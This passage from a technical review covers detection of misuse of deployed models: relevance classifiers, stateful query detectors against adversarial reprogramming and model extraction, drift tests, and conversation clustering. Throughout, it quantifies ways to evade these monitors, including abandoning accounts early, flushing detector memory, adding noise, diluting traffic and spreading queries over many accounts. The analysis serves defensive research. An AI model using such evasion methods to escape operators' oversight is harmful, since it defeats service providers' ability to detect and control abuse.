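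Now suppose that 1% of real traffic is off-topic. Of 10,000 messages, 100 are off-topic and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 legitimate messages, which is another 99. Half of all flags are wrong, although the classifier is no worse than before. In general, if π is the share of traffic that is off-topic, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate,

share of flags that are right = r·π / ( r·π + f·(1 − π) )

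For 10,000 messages, with r = 0.99 and f = 0.01, this gives:

| Off-topic share of traffic | Off-topic messages flagged | Legitimate messages flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The result is sensitive to rounding. A published precision of 0.99 could be rounded from anything between 0.985 and 0.995, so if 1% of traffic is off-topic, between about a third and 60% of flags would be wrong. For nine out of ten flags to be right with the same traffic, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.11%, or one in 900 legitimate messages. Measuring a rate that low takes many thousands of real, labelled messages.

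How much false flags matter depends on what the application does with flagged messages. If it refuses them all, a customer who sends 20 legitimate messages has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, assuming the errors are independent. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists milder responses, including asking the user to clarify, logging the message and sending it to a person for review. Rephrasing a request takes a genuine customer a few seconds. Having a person review 198 flags to find 99 off-topic requests may cost the shop more than the requests did.

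Raising the classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more off-topic messages through. The right setting depends on real traffic, which the operator hasn't seen before launch. Chua and colleagues report typical values between 0.4 and 0.6 at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which has used the classifier internally since September 2024.

### Where a relevance classifier stops working

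Chua and colleagues acknowledge that messages written by a language model may differ from those people send, and they recommend labelling a sample of real messages after launch and retraining on them. Their experiments were mostly in English, so a shop whose customers write in several languages would have to test each language.

The classifier judges each message on its own, and the paper leaves longer conversations to future work. "Can you do the same for the other one?" could refer to a second sofa or a second programming language, and it is impossible to tell which from the message alone. An operator could give the classifier the preceding messages too, but its training pairs contained no multi-message conversations.

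A relevance test also needs a boundary. Chua and colleagues say that "off-topic" loses much of its meaning if the system prompt is as open-ended as "Chat about anything". The test can't detect misuse of a general assistant, because the misusers' requests fall within the assistant's purpose. It works only slightly better for many narrower applications, because their system prompts, like many of those on AgentBuilder, set no limits on capability. For those applications, a classifier has to infer the boundary from a description of what the application does, and may flag requests that the developer would have allowed.

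## Matching queries by fingerprint and similarity

An attacker who searches for an adversarial program through a black-box service has to send near-copies, because every gradient estimate uses the same practice picture in many slightly different frames. In one setting of the 2022 detection study by Zheng and colleagues, the model receives each picture 56 times, once with the current frame and 55 times with the frame shifted slightly, each time in a different way. Each shift has a total length of 0.1 spread over 150,528 values, or about 0.0003 per value on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too small for anyone to tell the 56 pictures apart by eye.

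A stateful detector stores past queries and looks for this repetition. It doesn't need to judge whether any single picture is abnormal, a task at which most stateless detectors fail. Researchers developed stateful detectors to catch people searching for adversarial examples, and Zheng and colleagues then tried using one to detect reprogramming.

### Distance to the nearest stored queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the approach for services whose customers have accounts. Their detector handles each query as follows:

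1. An encoder, a small neural network separate from the protected model, turns the picture into a short list of numbers.
2. The detector finds the *k* stored queries from the same account whose lists are closest to the new one.
3. It averages those *k* distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the operator clears the account's stored queries and blocks the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query triggered the block.

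Suppose *k* is 3 and the threshold is 1. If a picture is at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from its nearest neighbours, the average is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the detector flags it. If a customer uploads the same photo twice, the second copy might be at distances 0, 2 and 4. The average is then 2, so the detector does not flag it.

The detector could compare raw pixels instead, but rotating or moving a picture slightly changes many pixels at once, and Chen and colleagues found that attackers could evade a pixel comparison this way. Storing every customer's pictures would also take a lot of space and raise privacy problems. They therefore trained the encoder on pairs of pictures. Write e_i and e_p for the codes of two similar pictures, and e_j and e_n for the codes of two dissimilar ones. Training minimises

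‖e_i − e_p‖² + max( 0, m² − ‖e_j − e_n‖² )

The left-hand term pulls similar pictures together. The right-hand term pushes dissimilar pictures apart and is zero once the distance between them is at least *m*.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if they arrived in random order. They measure success by the number of accounts the attacker needs, assuming that each new account requires a resource such as a valid credit card or phone number.

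The detector checks only the queries it receives, so it cannot detect a search that the attacker runs entirely on a surrogate model before submitting the result. For adversarial examples, Chen and colleagues suggest countering this with adversarial training that uses several models. That may not help against reprogramming, because ordinary adversarial training did not stop an adversarial program from working when Elsayed and colleagues tested it.

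### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blocking accounts does little against someone who can open thousands of them. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) instead compare each query with those of all users and reject the ones that match. The comparison must be very fast, and comparing images pixel by pixel is too slow. On their server, comparing one ImageNet picture with a million stored ones this way took 23 minutes.

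Blacklight replaces the encoder with a fingerprint that needs no training:

1. Round every colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, into bands 50 wide. Values of 60 and 63 then become the same, and most tiny changes disappear.
2. Write all the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 or 50 values along it, one step at a time. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values and, with a window of 20, gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
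3. Apply a cryptographic hash function to each segment, together with a secret random number. Identical segments give identical hashes, while any difference gives an unrelated one.
4. Sort the hashes as numbers and keep the top 50. These are the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

Hashes behave like random numbers, so keeping the top 50 is like taking a random sample of the segments, except that it picks the same segments whenever they are present. Two pictures that share 90% of their segments have about 45 of their 50 hashes in common. An attacker who doesn't know the secret number can't work out which segments the fingerprint contains.

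If *D* of a picture's *N* segments differ from those of a stored picture, the chance that Blacklight flags the pair is at most

Σ C(N−D, j) · C(D, 50−j) / C(N, 50), summed from j = 26 to j = 50

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the chance that more than half of a random sample of 50 segments comes from the shared ones. It is about 99.8% if the pictures share 70% of their segments, 44% if they share half and 0.1% if they share 30%. Li and colleagues found that measured rates followed this bound closely, so the fingerprint separates near-copies sharply from everything else.

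Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded in tests covering five ways of searching for adversarial examples and four image tasks. For every method except a slow one called Boundary, it flagged 95% to 100% of the attack queries and detected the attack within two to seven queries on average. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures triggered it.

When Blacklight rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This result overstates Blacklight's effect a little, because in seven of the twenty combinations fewer than half of the attacks would have finished in that many queries even without a defence.

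On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues ran the two detectors side by side:

| Attack | Queries flagged, Chen and colleagues | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attacks that still succeed, Chen and colleagues | Attacks that still succeed, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, using labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
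| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The older detector's low figures are mostly due to its design. With k = 50, it has to store 50 queries before it can flag one, and it clears its memory after each flag, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%. The comparison still shows that the detector's success depends on blocked attackers not returning.

Fingerprints also take little space to store and little time to search. A fingerprint of fifty 32-byte hashes takes up 1,600 bytes (the paper prints 160, apparently by mistake), so a million queries need less than 2 GB. Blacklight's lookups took about the same few milliseconds however many fingerprints it had stored, whereas the older detector's search time grew in proportion to the number of stored queries.

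The operator has to empty the store from time to time, so Li and colleagues considered an attacker who waits for each reset. With daily resets, the fastest of the five attack methods would have taken 1,092 days. Larger changes to the picture were a bigger problem for Blacklight, which detected only 40% of the Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks when attackers could alter pictures four times as much as usual.

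An attacker reprogramming a model can alter a picture by any amount, because the frame can be as bright as they like. But the repeated queries used to search for a program still have to differ very little from one another, and rounding pixel values into bands would remove most of that difference. Blacklight should therefore detect the search, although Li and colleagues tested it only on adversarial examples.

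### The direct test on reprogramming

Zheng and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' detector with k = 50. They protected AlexNet and ResNet 50, both trained on ImageNet, and set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures would trigger the detector. The attacker's tasks were grading diabetic retinopathy and classifying skin lesions.

They ran each attack as if it came from a single user and cleared the detector's memory after every detection, as if the attacker had moved to a new account. If *Q* is the number of queries and *D* the number of detections, their score is

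(k + 1) · D / Q

The factor k + 1 is included because the detector can flag at most one query in 51. For the attack on AlexNet with skin lesions, it made 980 detections in 51,480 queries, which gives 51 × 980 / 51,480 = 97.1%. Those detections are 1.9% of all queries, about the same share as in the comparison with Blacklight. The two papers therefore report similar performance, though it looks much better when multiplied by k + 1.

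They also tested an attacker who first computes a program on a surrogate model with white-box access, then improves it with a few queries to the target. Here each of the two networks served as the surrogate for the other:

| Task and target | Start of the search | Queries | Detections | Score | Accuracy of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | Random | 51,480 | 980 | 97.1% | 79.7% |
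| Skin lesions, AlexNet | Surrogate | 4,680 | 78 | 85.0% | 78.7% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet 50 | Random | 51,480 | 973 | 96.4% | 79.1% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet 50 | Surrogate | 4,680 | 73 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| Retinopathy, AlexNet | Random | 134,400 | 2,266 | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| Retinopathy, AlexNet | Surrogate | 14,400 | 208 | 73.7% | 80.0% |
| Retinopathy, ResNet 50 | Random | 134,400 | 2,237 | 84.9% | 78.2% |
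| Retinopathy, ResNet 50 | Surrogate | 14,400 | 193 | 68.4% | 77.6% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the defence is less effective against an attacker with a surrogate but still works. The scores support this, as the score for AlexNet and skin lesions falls only from 97.1% to 85.0%. But the burden on the attacker is the number of accounts needed, which falls from 980 to 78, while the program loses one percentage point of accuracy. Across the four pairs, the number of detections falls by a factor of 11 to 13.

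The score doesn't show this because it is a rate per query. Dividing 51 by the score gives the average number of queries an account lasts, which is 52.5 at a score of 97.1% and 60 at 85.0%. The detector is nearly as quick in both cases, but the attacker with a surrogate needs far fewer queries.

An attacker could also evade a detector with a perfect score by abandoning each account after 50 queries, because the detector can't judge an account before its 51st. The 4,680 queries would then need 94 accounts, not many more than the about 79 needed by an attacker who keeps getting caught. In effect, the defence lets each account make 50 to 75 similar queries. Whether that deters anyone depends on the price of an account, which Zheng and colleagues didn't estimate.

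It is hard to tell how much the surrogate helped, because the searches that started from one used only five or ten shifted copies of each picture, while those from a random start used 45 to 65. Zheng and colleagues do not report a search from a random start with five copies, or the accuracy of the transferred program before any queries to the target. The queries to the target probably mattered, since frames transferred badly between networks in the informal trials of 2018.

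The surrogate and the target were also trained on the same data, an advantage that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge an attacker can't usually expect. An attacker without that data might first have to copy the target by querying it, and other detectors are designed to catch that. One of them, SEAT, can force someone copying a model to use as many as 65 accounts, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023).

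### What the query counts leave out

The paper describes ten passes through the training pictures, but all the listed query totals match one pass through the test pictures, as with the retinopathy search. For skin lesions, the full search would take 7,800 × 66 × 10, or about 5.1 million queries, exactly a hundred times the listed number. The total for the search from a surrogate would also be a hundred times larger.

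The researchers may have run the detector on one pass through the test pictures instead of on the whole search. If so, the scores may still be roughly right, but the detection counts would be far too low. At one detection per 52.5 queries, the attacker would use up about 98,000 accounts in the full search and about 7,800 in the search from a surrogate, still a twelvefold reduction. An attacker can also use far fewer queries. Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed Microsoft's service with 10,230, which would use up about 200 accounts at the same rate.

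The detector also had unlimited memory. If it kept only the last 10,000 queries from each account, an attacker could send 10,000 unrelated pictures to push out the queries that reveal the attack. Zheng and colleagues calculate that doing this 73 times would cost around $1,000 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries. Each time costs $15, so it is worth doing only if a new account costs more than that.

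Their encoder was only 62.6% or 64.0% accurate, depending on picture size. This probably did little to hinder the detection of near-copies, which are much easier to match than the pairs in the encoder's test. The choice of training pairs is a bigger concern. Chen and colleagues treated two pictures as similar if they looked alike, such as a photo of a dog and the same photo slightly rotated. Zheng and colleagues treated them as similar if they belonged to the same ImageNet class, so their encoder learned to put different dogs of one breed close together. A random stream of ImageNet pictures rarely contains 50 dogs of one breed, but a breeder's account might contain only such pictures.

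The 2022 preprint says its main limitation is that it did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. The 2023 journal version adds such a test, with the attacker adding random noise to every query to hide the similarity between queries. Even the weakest noise ruined the attack. For skin lesions and AlexNet, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 18.4%, although the detector's score also fell, from 94.0% to 77.3%. With much stronger noise, the detector detected almost nothing, but the programs were little better than random ones.

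This result rules out one crude method of evasion but doesn't show how a more careful attacker would do. The weakest noise has a length of about √(150,528 × 0.001), or 12, whereas the shift whose effect the attacker is trying to measure has a length of 0.1. If every query gets fresh noise, the measurements contain almost nothing but noise. Consistent with this, accuracy was nearly the same with two shifted copies of each picture as with 55.

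### Detection against false alarms

A looser threshold catches more attacks but also flags more customers. Hooda and colleagues tried to put a mathematical limit on this trade-off, starting with a simple detector that rounds each value in a picture to the nearest whole number and flags a query if an earlier one rounded to the same result.

Take pictures that consist of a single value. Ordinary pictures are normally distributed around whole numbers, each around its own. One that strays more than 0.5 from its number rounds to somebody else's, and counts as a false positive. The attacker adds a normally distributed shift with standard deviation β to a picture. If α_fp is the false positive rate and α_det the share of attack queries that the detector flags, then

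α_det ≤ 1 − ( 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) ) · ( 1 − α_fp )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *z*. The expression 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the chance that a shift is larger than 0.5 in either direction. The highest possible detection rates are:

| Size of the attacker's shifts (β) | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 71.4% |
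| 1 | 38.4% | 44.5% |

In this example, the limit depends heavily on the size of the attacker's shifts, but accepting a hundred times as many false alarms raises it only slightly.

For a picture with *d* values, Hooda and colleagues raise the expression 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) to the power *d*. That is the chance that every value moves by more than 0.5, but a single such value is enough to escape this detector. Their bound is therefore true but weaker than it could be. The argument in their proof supports

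α_det ≤ 1 − [ 1 − ( 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1 )^d ] · ( 1 − α_fp )

With ten values, β = 0.25 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, this limits detection to 62.8%, whereas the printed formula gives a limit of nearly 100%.

Their general theorem covers detectors that measure distances between codes, as Chen and colleagues' does. It assumes that the encoder stretches the distance between two pictures by a factor of at least K_L and at most K_U. If *M* is the average distance between two ordinary pictures and δ is the attacker's shift,

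α_det ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp) )

The proof first shows that a threshold τ can catch a shift δ only if ‖δ‖ is at most τ/K_L. By Markov's inequality, τ can't exceed K_U·M/(1 − α_fp) without flagging too many pairs of ordinary pictures.

This bound barely limits detection in practice. Both K_U/K_L and 1/(1 − α_fp) are at least 1, so the limit is well below 100% only if the attacker's shifts are about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than unrelated pictures are. For such attacks, the theorem allows almost perfect detection with no false alarms.

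The measurements are better evidence for a trade-off. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, which uses another kind of image hash, on random samples of up to a million pictures. Catching more attack queries always meant more false positives, and larger shifts made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once β exceeded 0.01. The larger shifts that help an attacker evade detection also gave worse estimates of the gradient.

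In the general theorem, the false positive rate is the chance that two ordinary pictures match. A detector like Blacklight compares each query with every stored query, so its false positive rate per query is higher. If it stores a million queries and the comparisons are independent, a one-in-a-billion chance of a match per pair leads to 0.1% of legitimate queries matching at least one stored query. A one-in-a-million chance per pair raises that to 63%.

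### Customers who repeat themselves

Most pictures in ImageNet or CIFAR-10 differ from one another, so thresholds set on those collections may be wrong for a real service. A security camera that submits a frame every second sends near-copies all night, and Chen and colleagues' detector could block the camera's owner in under a minute. A shop that photographs its whole catalogue on the same white background, or an office that scans the same form hundreds of times a day, has a similar problem. If the detector compares queries across all users, two customers who upload the same popular picture will match even if each uploads it only once.

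How much this matters depends on what the operator does after a match. Blocking the account is the harshest option. Blacklight rejects the query, so the customer loses one answer for each match, but the security camera would get hardly any answers.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, suggest returning the stored answer to the earlier matching query instead. This suits customers who send nearly identical pictures, since the right answer is usually the same. An attacker measuring small differences in the model's scores would find none. However, the operator has to store answers as well as codes, and the camera may get an outdated answer when something small but important changes in the picture.

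AdvQDet also uses a better encoder, which Wang and colleagues made by prompt tuning CLIP's image encoder. They trained it to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar codes to different pictures. Half of the loss comes from pairs with ordinary alterations such as cropping or rotation, and half from pairs that they also perturbed with a white-box attack, to make it harder for an attacker to give near-copies dissimilar codes.

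On five image collections and seven attacks, AdvQDet detected on average 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. The best earlier detector was more than 48 percentage points worse. Wang and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have defeated several earlier detectors, including Blacklight, and report that their own withstood three kinds of adaptive attack. That is encouraging, but designers rarely attack their own defence as hard as others do.

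### A finished program in use

All these tests look for the queries an attacker makes while searching for a program. An attacker with white-box access to a copy of the model can search on that copy instead, so the service receives only queries that contain the finished program. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether a detector would notice those queries. It seems likely in principle, because the frame is identical in every query.

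For Blacklight, a rough calculation is possible. Two queries with the same frame but different pictures in the middle share every segment that lies wholly inside the frame. The table assumes windows of 50 values and pictures with no segments in common:

| Set-up | Frame's share of the pixels | Segments wholly inside the frame | Expected matches out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of 28 × 28 in 299 × 299, as in 2018 | 99% | 99% | About 49 |
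| Medical images of 200 × 200 in 299 × 299, as in Tsai and colleagues' tests | 55% | 52% | About 25 |
| Medical images of 200 × 200 in 224 × 224, as in Zheng and colleagues' tests | 20% | 14% | About 6 |

Blacklight requires more than 25 matches, so in the first set-up it should flag the second digit an attacker submits, even from a different account. The second set-up is right at the threshold, and the third would usually escape detection. An operator could lower the threshold, but Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.74% on CIFAR-10 at 15 matches, and lowering the threshold to six would likely raise that rate. Comparing only the outer edge of each picture would test for a frame more directly, but it would also match every photo with a plain white border.

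The surrogate experiment provides some indirect evidence for Chen and colleagues' detector. With five shifted copies of each picture, at most five of a query's 50 nearest neighbours can show the same skin lesion, and the other 45 or more must show different lesions inside nearly the same frame. The detector still flagged about one query in every 60, so it was matching different pictures, much as it would have to with a finished program.

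The frame may not be the reason, however, because an encoder trained on everyday photographs may represent all skin lesions similarly. Results for retinopathy are also less consistent. In the test with the weakest noise and two shifted copies per picture, the detector found nothing in 7,200 retinopathy queries, while its score for skin lesions was still between 63% and 68%. A proper test would submit new items with a finished frame, then the same items without it.

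If a detector does recognise the frame, returning stored answers would be particularly effective, because the attacker's program is useful only if the answer changes with the picture in the middle. A service that treated every query as a copy of the first would return the same label each time, so every digit would be classified as, say, a 3. The attacker would have to change the frame often enough to avoid a match, which means computing many programs instead of one.

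### Prompts instead of pictures

Fingerprinting was used on text before it was adapted to images. Li and colleagues list earlier uses in finding plagiarised code, malware and spam, and leave its application to language models for later work. An operator could compute overlapping hashes of prompts, but the method is suited to detecting only some kinds of misuse.

An attacker who searches for a text program through queries submits many rewritten versions of the same items, so the search should leave a pattern much like the one for images. A customer who asks a furniture shop's chatbot for a sorting function sends a single message without searching, and that message need not resemble any stored query. Requests from ten people for ten different Python functions may share hardly any wording.

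Matching is more promising for software that passes other people's requests to a chatbot. A programming assistant may put the same long instructions in front of every question, and these would act like the frame around a picture. If the instructions are 3,000 words long and the question is 300, about nine tenths of the segments will match from one request to the next, whoever sends them. An attacker can shorten or reword the instructions, but this takes effort and may make the answers worse.

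Legitimate prompts overlap with each other even more than pictures do. Thousands of customers write "Where is my order?", and many applications add the same template to every message. In a conversation, the application usually resends the whole history, so each prompt contains almost all of the previous one. An operator would have to remove the template and the history and compare only what the user has just written. The short messages that remain have few segments to match, and the most common messages would be ordinary customer questions.

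## Watching the statistics of the whole stream

Ten programming questions in a row are odd traffic for a furniture shop's chatbot, even if no two are similar enough for a detector to match. An operator can check whether the queries from one account, or across the whole service, still look normal as a group. To do this, the operator needs a measure of normal traffic and enough queries to tell a real change from chance.

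### Distances that should follow a bell curve

*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for model extraction. Many clients who copy a model through queries start with natural pictures and then make synthetic ones by moving each picture a fixed step in pixel space. The fixed step shows up in the distances between queries. The detector handles each client separately:

1. It measures the distance from the new picture to the nearest stored picture that came from the same client and got the same label.
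2. It adds this distance to the client's list. It stores the picture too, unless the distance is unusually small.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
4. It tests whether the remaining distances follow a normal distribution, and flags the client if they fit too poorly.

The test is the Shapiro-Wilk test. With the distances sorted from x₁ to x_n and x̄ as their mean, it calculates

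W = ( Σ a_i·x_i )² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

where the constants a_i depend on the values that a sorted normal sample would have on average. W is close to 1 for a normal sample and lower for one with spikes. The detector flags the client if W is below a threshold δ.

The researchers expected a normal distribution because the distance between two random points in a bounded space is nearly normal. That result doesn't strictly apply to distances from the nearest of many points, so the method depends on how real queries behave. The researchers tested this on a classifier for MNIST digits and one for German traffic signs. The four right-hand columns show how many queries each extraction attack made before detection:

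| Classifier and δ | False positive rate | TRAMER | PAPERNOT | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not tested |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The TRAMER attack starts with 5,000 random pictures, and the others start with 100 natural digits or 430 natural signs. Most detections therefore came within a few dozen queries of the switch to artificial pictures. The detector missed T-RND at the lower thresholds because its steps were so large that the distances between its queries resembled those between natural pictures.

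Raising δ to 0.94 caught that attack but caused many false alarms for simulated clients who photographed the same sign repeatedly while driving towards it. The 0.1% in the last row excludes these clients. The false positive rates are also per block of 50 queries. A client who sends 6,000 queries fills 120 blocks, so if the blocks were independent, a rate of 0.6% would give about half of such clients at least one false alarm. The alarms are probably concentrated in fewer clients, but an operator who blocks accounts needs the rate per client.

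Attackers can also send dummy queries that fill in the bell curve. The researchers estimated that this takes three to ten dummy queries for each attack query. That is a lower limit, because they chose ideal distances without constructing the pictures. Simple attempts with random noise failed. Dividing the attack among several clients is easier, and the researchers concede that it would defeat the detector. Attackers can also use only natural pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to KnockoffNets, an extraction attack that does this.

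### What would carry over to reprogramming

The researchers didn't test PRADA on reprogramming, but it would probably flag a black-box search that uses 55 shifted copies of each practice picture. Such a search produces 55 tiny distances for every large jump to a new picture, so the distances are far from a bell curve.

However, the third step may remove the evidence. If fewer than one distance in ten is a jump and the jumps are about equal, they all lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the detector discards them. The remaining distances are tiny and nearly equal, but they could still pass the normality test because W depends only on the shape of their distribution. An operator could avoid this by also checking the average distance. Nearest-neighbour and fingerprint detectors look for such near-copies directly.

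PRADA would probably miss a finished program. The same frame surrounds every digit, so it cancels out when the detector subtracts one picture from another, leaving the distance between the digits themselves. Natural digits caused no false alarms at a threshold of 0.96. The operator has to compare the account's queries with other users' queries to notice the frame.

### Comparing recent traffic with a reference

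A two-sample test makes that comparison between queries from a period the operator trusts and a set of recent ones. It calculates how often two sets from the same source would differ by chance at least as much as these do. If the result is below a threshold such as 5%, the test reports drift.

Pictures contain too many values for this to work well directly. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of condensing them and got the best results from the deployed classifier's own output scores. With ten classes, each picture becomes ten numbers. For each of the ten, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the score *z* at which the two sets differ most:

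largest gap = max over z of | F_reference(z) − F_recent(z) |

where F(z) is the share of scores at or below *z*. Ten tests have ten chances to raise a false alarm, so each has to reach the 0.5% level for an overall level of 5%.

An adversarial program would show up in these scores. If ordinary traffic is spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the ten fish and birds that the 2018 digit frames use make up 1% of the answers. An account that gets only those ten labels stands out after a handful of queries, but so does a legitimate account belonging to an aquarium shop. An attacker could make the program harder to detect by choosing labels that are more common in ordinary traffic, or by using several labels for each class.

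Rabanser and colleagues altered some of the pictures in MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, for example by adding noise, rotating them or turning them into adversarial examples. These are the shares of trials in which the best method noticed:

| Share of pictures affected | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

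The averages combine easy and hard cases. With 10,000 pictures, the method detected adversarial examples in 90% of trials and the faintest noise in 10%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when only a tenth of the data is unusual. They also say their method isn't a defence against worst-case attacks, because many different inputs produce the same scores.

### How a small share disappears in the average

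A small share of out-of-scope queries is hard to notice because it barely changes the average of the whole stream. A monitor can score each query for how unusual it is, with the scores scaled so that normal traffic has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a share *e* of the traffic is out of scope and scores one standard deviation higher on average, the mean of the whole stream rises by *e*.

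The mean of *n* queries also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the mean is more than 1.96/√n from zero. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the true shift has to be larger than that by another 0.84/√n. This gives

e = (1.96 + 0.84) / √n

n = 7.84 / e²

The operator needs 784 queries to notice a share of 10%, and 78,400 to notice a share of 1%. Both numbers double if the operator has to estimate the normal mean from a reference set of the same size.

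Grouping the queries by account solves much of the problem. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, and one of them sent all 784 out-of-scope queries among the 78,400. Within that account *e* is 1, so eight queries are enough. But testing every account at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the operator has to raise the critical value from 1.96 to 4.57. The test then needs 30 queries from the account, which is still far fewer than 784.

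The attacker can weaken the test again by mixing in ordinary queries. If only one query in ten is out of scope, the operator needs about 2,930 queries to detect the misuse, of which 293 are out of scope. Spreading the work over many accounts is more effective. With five queries from each of 157 accounts, the test has about a 1% chance of flagging each account, so the attacker loses only one or two.

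Hou and colleagues found code for selecting or rotating accounts on 19.1% of the paths they studied. They point out that each request can pass the provider's checks even when the combined use exceeds the limit for one user.

### Accounts that work together

An operator can respond by grouping accounts that share something, such as a payment card or an unusual rhythm of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a large-scale case of this. The company attributes three campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, or roughly 670 per account, to train their own models.

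One network of resellers used both kinds of dilution by running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing this traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is unremarkable by itself. According to Anthropic, the pattern became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the DeepSeek campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

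A few weeks earlier, Google's threat intelligence group had announced that it had disrupted similar attacks (The Hacker News, 2026). These announcements are evidence that providers can find some coordinated groups, but they don't show how reliably. Anthropic's report contains no detection rate or false positive rate, and the company can't count the campaigns it missed.

### Topics, sessions, volume and refusals

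Much of the published advice on monitoring language-model applications is untested. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* is a position paper that recommends what to log and doesn't measure how many attacks the logs would reveal. Several of its suggestions could help to detect out-of-scope use:

- **Topics:** Measure how far the embedding of each query lies from clusters of past harmless queries.
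- **Session intent:** Score every turn of a conversation for safety and look for a sudden or lasting decline.
- **Volume:** Track the length of prompts and compare the cost of serving each user with the normal cost.
- **Refusals:** Treat repeated attempts to get round a refusal as a sign of misuse.

The paper proposes most of these for other threats, so an operator would have to adapt them. For example, if a customer stops asking about sofas and starts asking for sorting functions, a safety score wouldn't fall, but the session average of a relevance classifier's scores would change.

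Volume is probably the most useful statistic for a shop to watch. The accounts that cost the shop the most are also the easiest to detect, unless a relay spreads thousands of requests over many accounts.

Counting refusals over several messages can detect off-topic use more reliably than a single refusal. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate messages and correctly refuses 70% of off-topic ones. If the errors are independent, a legitimate customer has a 0.1% chance of getting at least three refusals in five messages, compared with 84% for someone who sends only off-topic requests. Real errors are less independent, because a customer who is wrongly refused is likely to rephrase the same question and be refused again.

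### Clusters of conversations

All these measures require the operator to decide in advance what to count. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had specified. A language model summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what task the user wants done. An algorithm then groups summaries with similar embeddings, and another language model writes a title and description for each group.

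Clio reconstructed the correct categories for 19,476 synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. This test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how well it detects misuse. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a shop could afford one every month. A group of conversations labeled "write and debug Python code" would stand out among questions about deliveries, even if the system prompt set no limits.

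A single customer with an unusual request wouldn't form a group, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. But staff have used it to find coordinated use that looked harmless in each conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Staff also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some of the abuse used formats that simple text matching would have missed. Tamkin and colleagues don't estimate what share of such abuse Clio finds.

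Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that a badly worded question can produce misleading groups, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. If Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, so an operator who asks which off-topic task each customer wanted should allow the answer "none".

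### Normal traffic also changes

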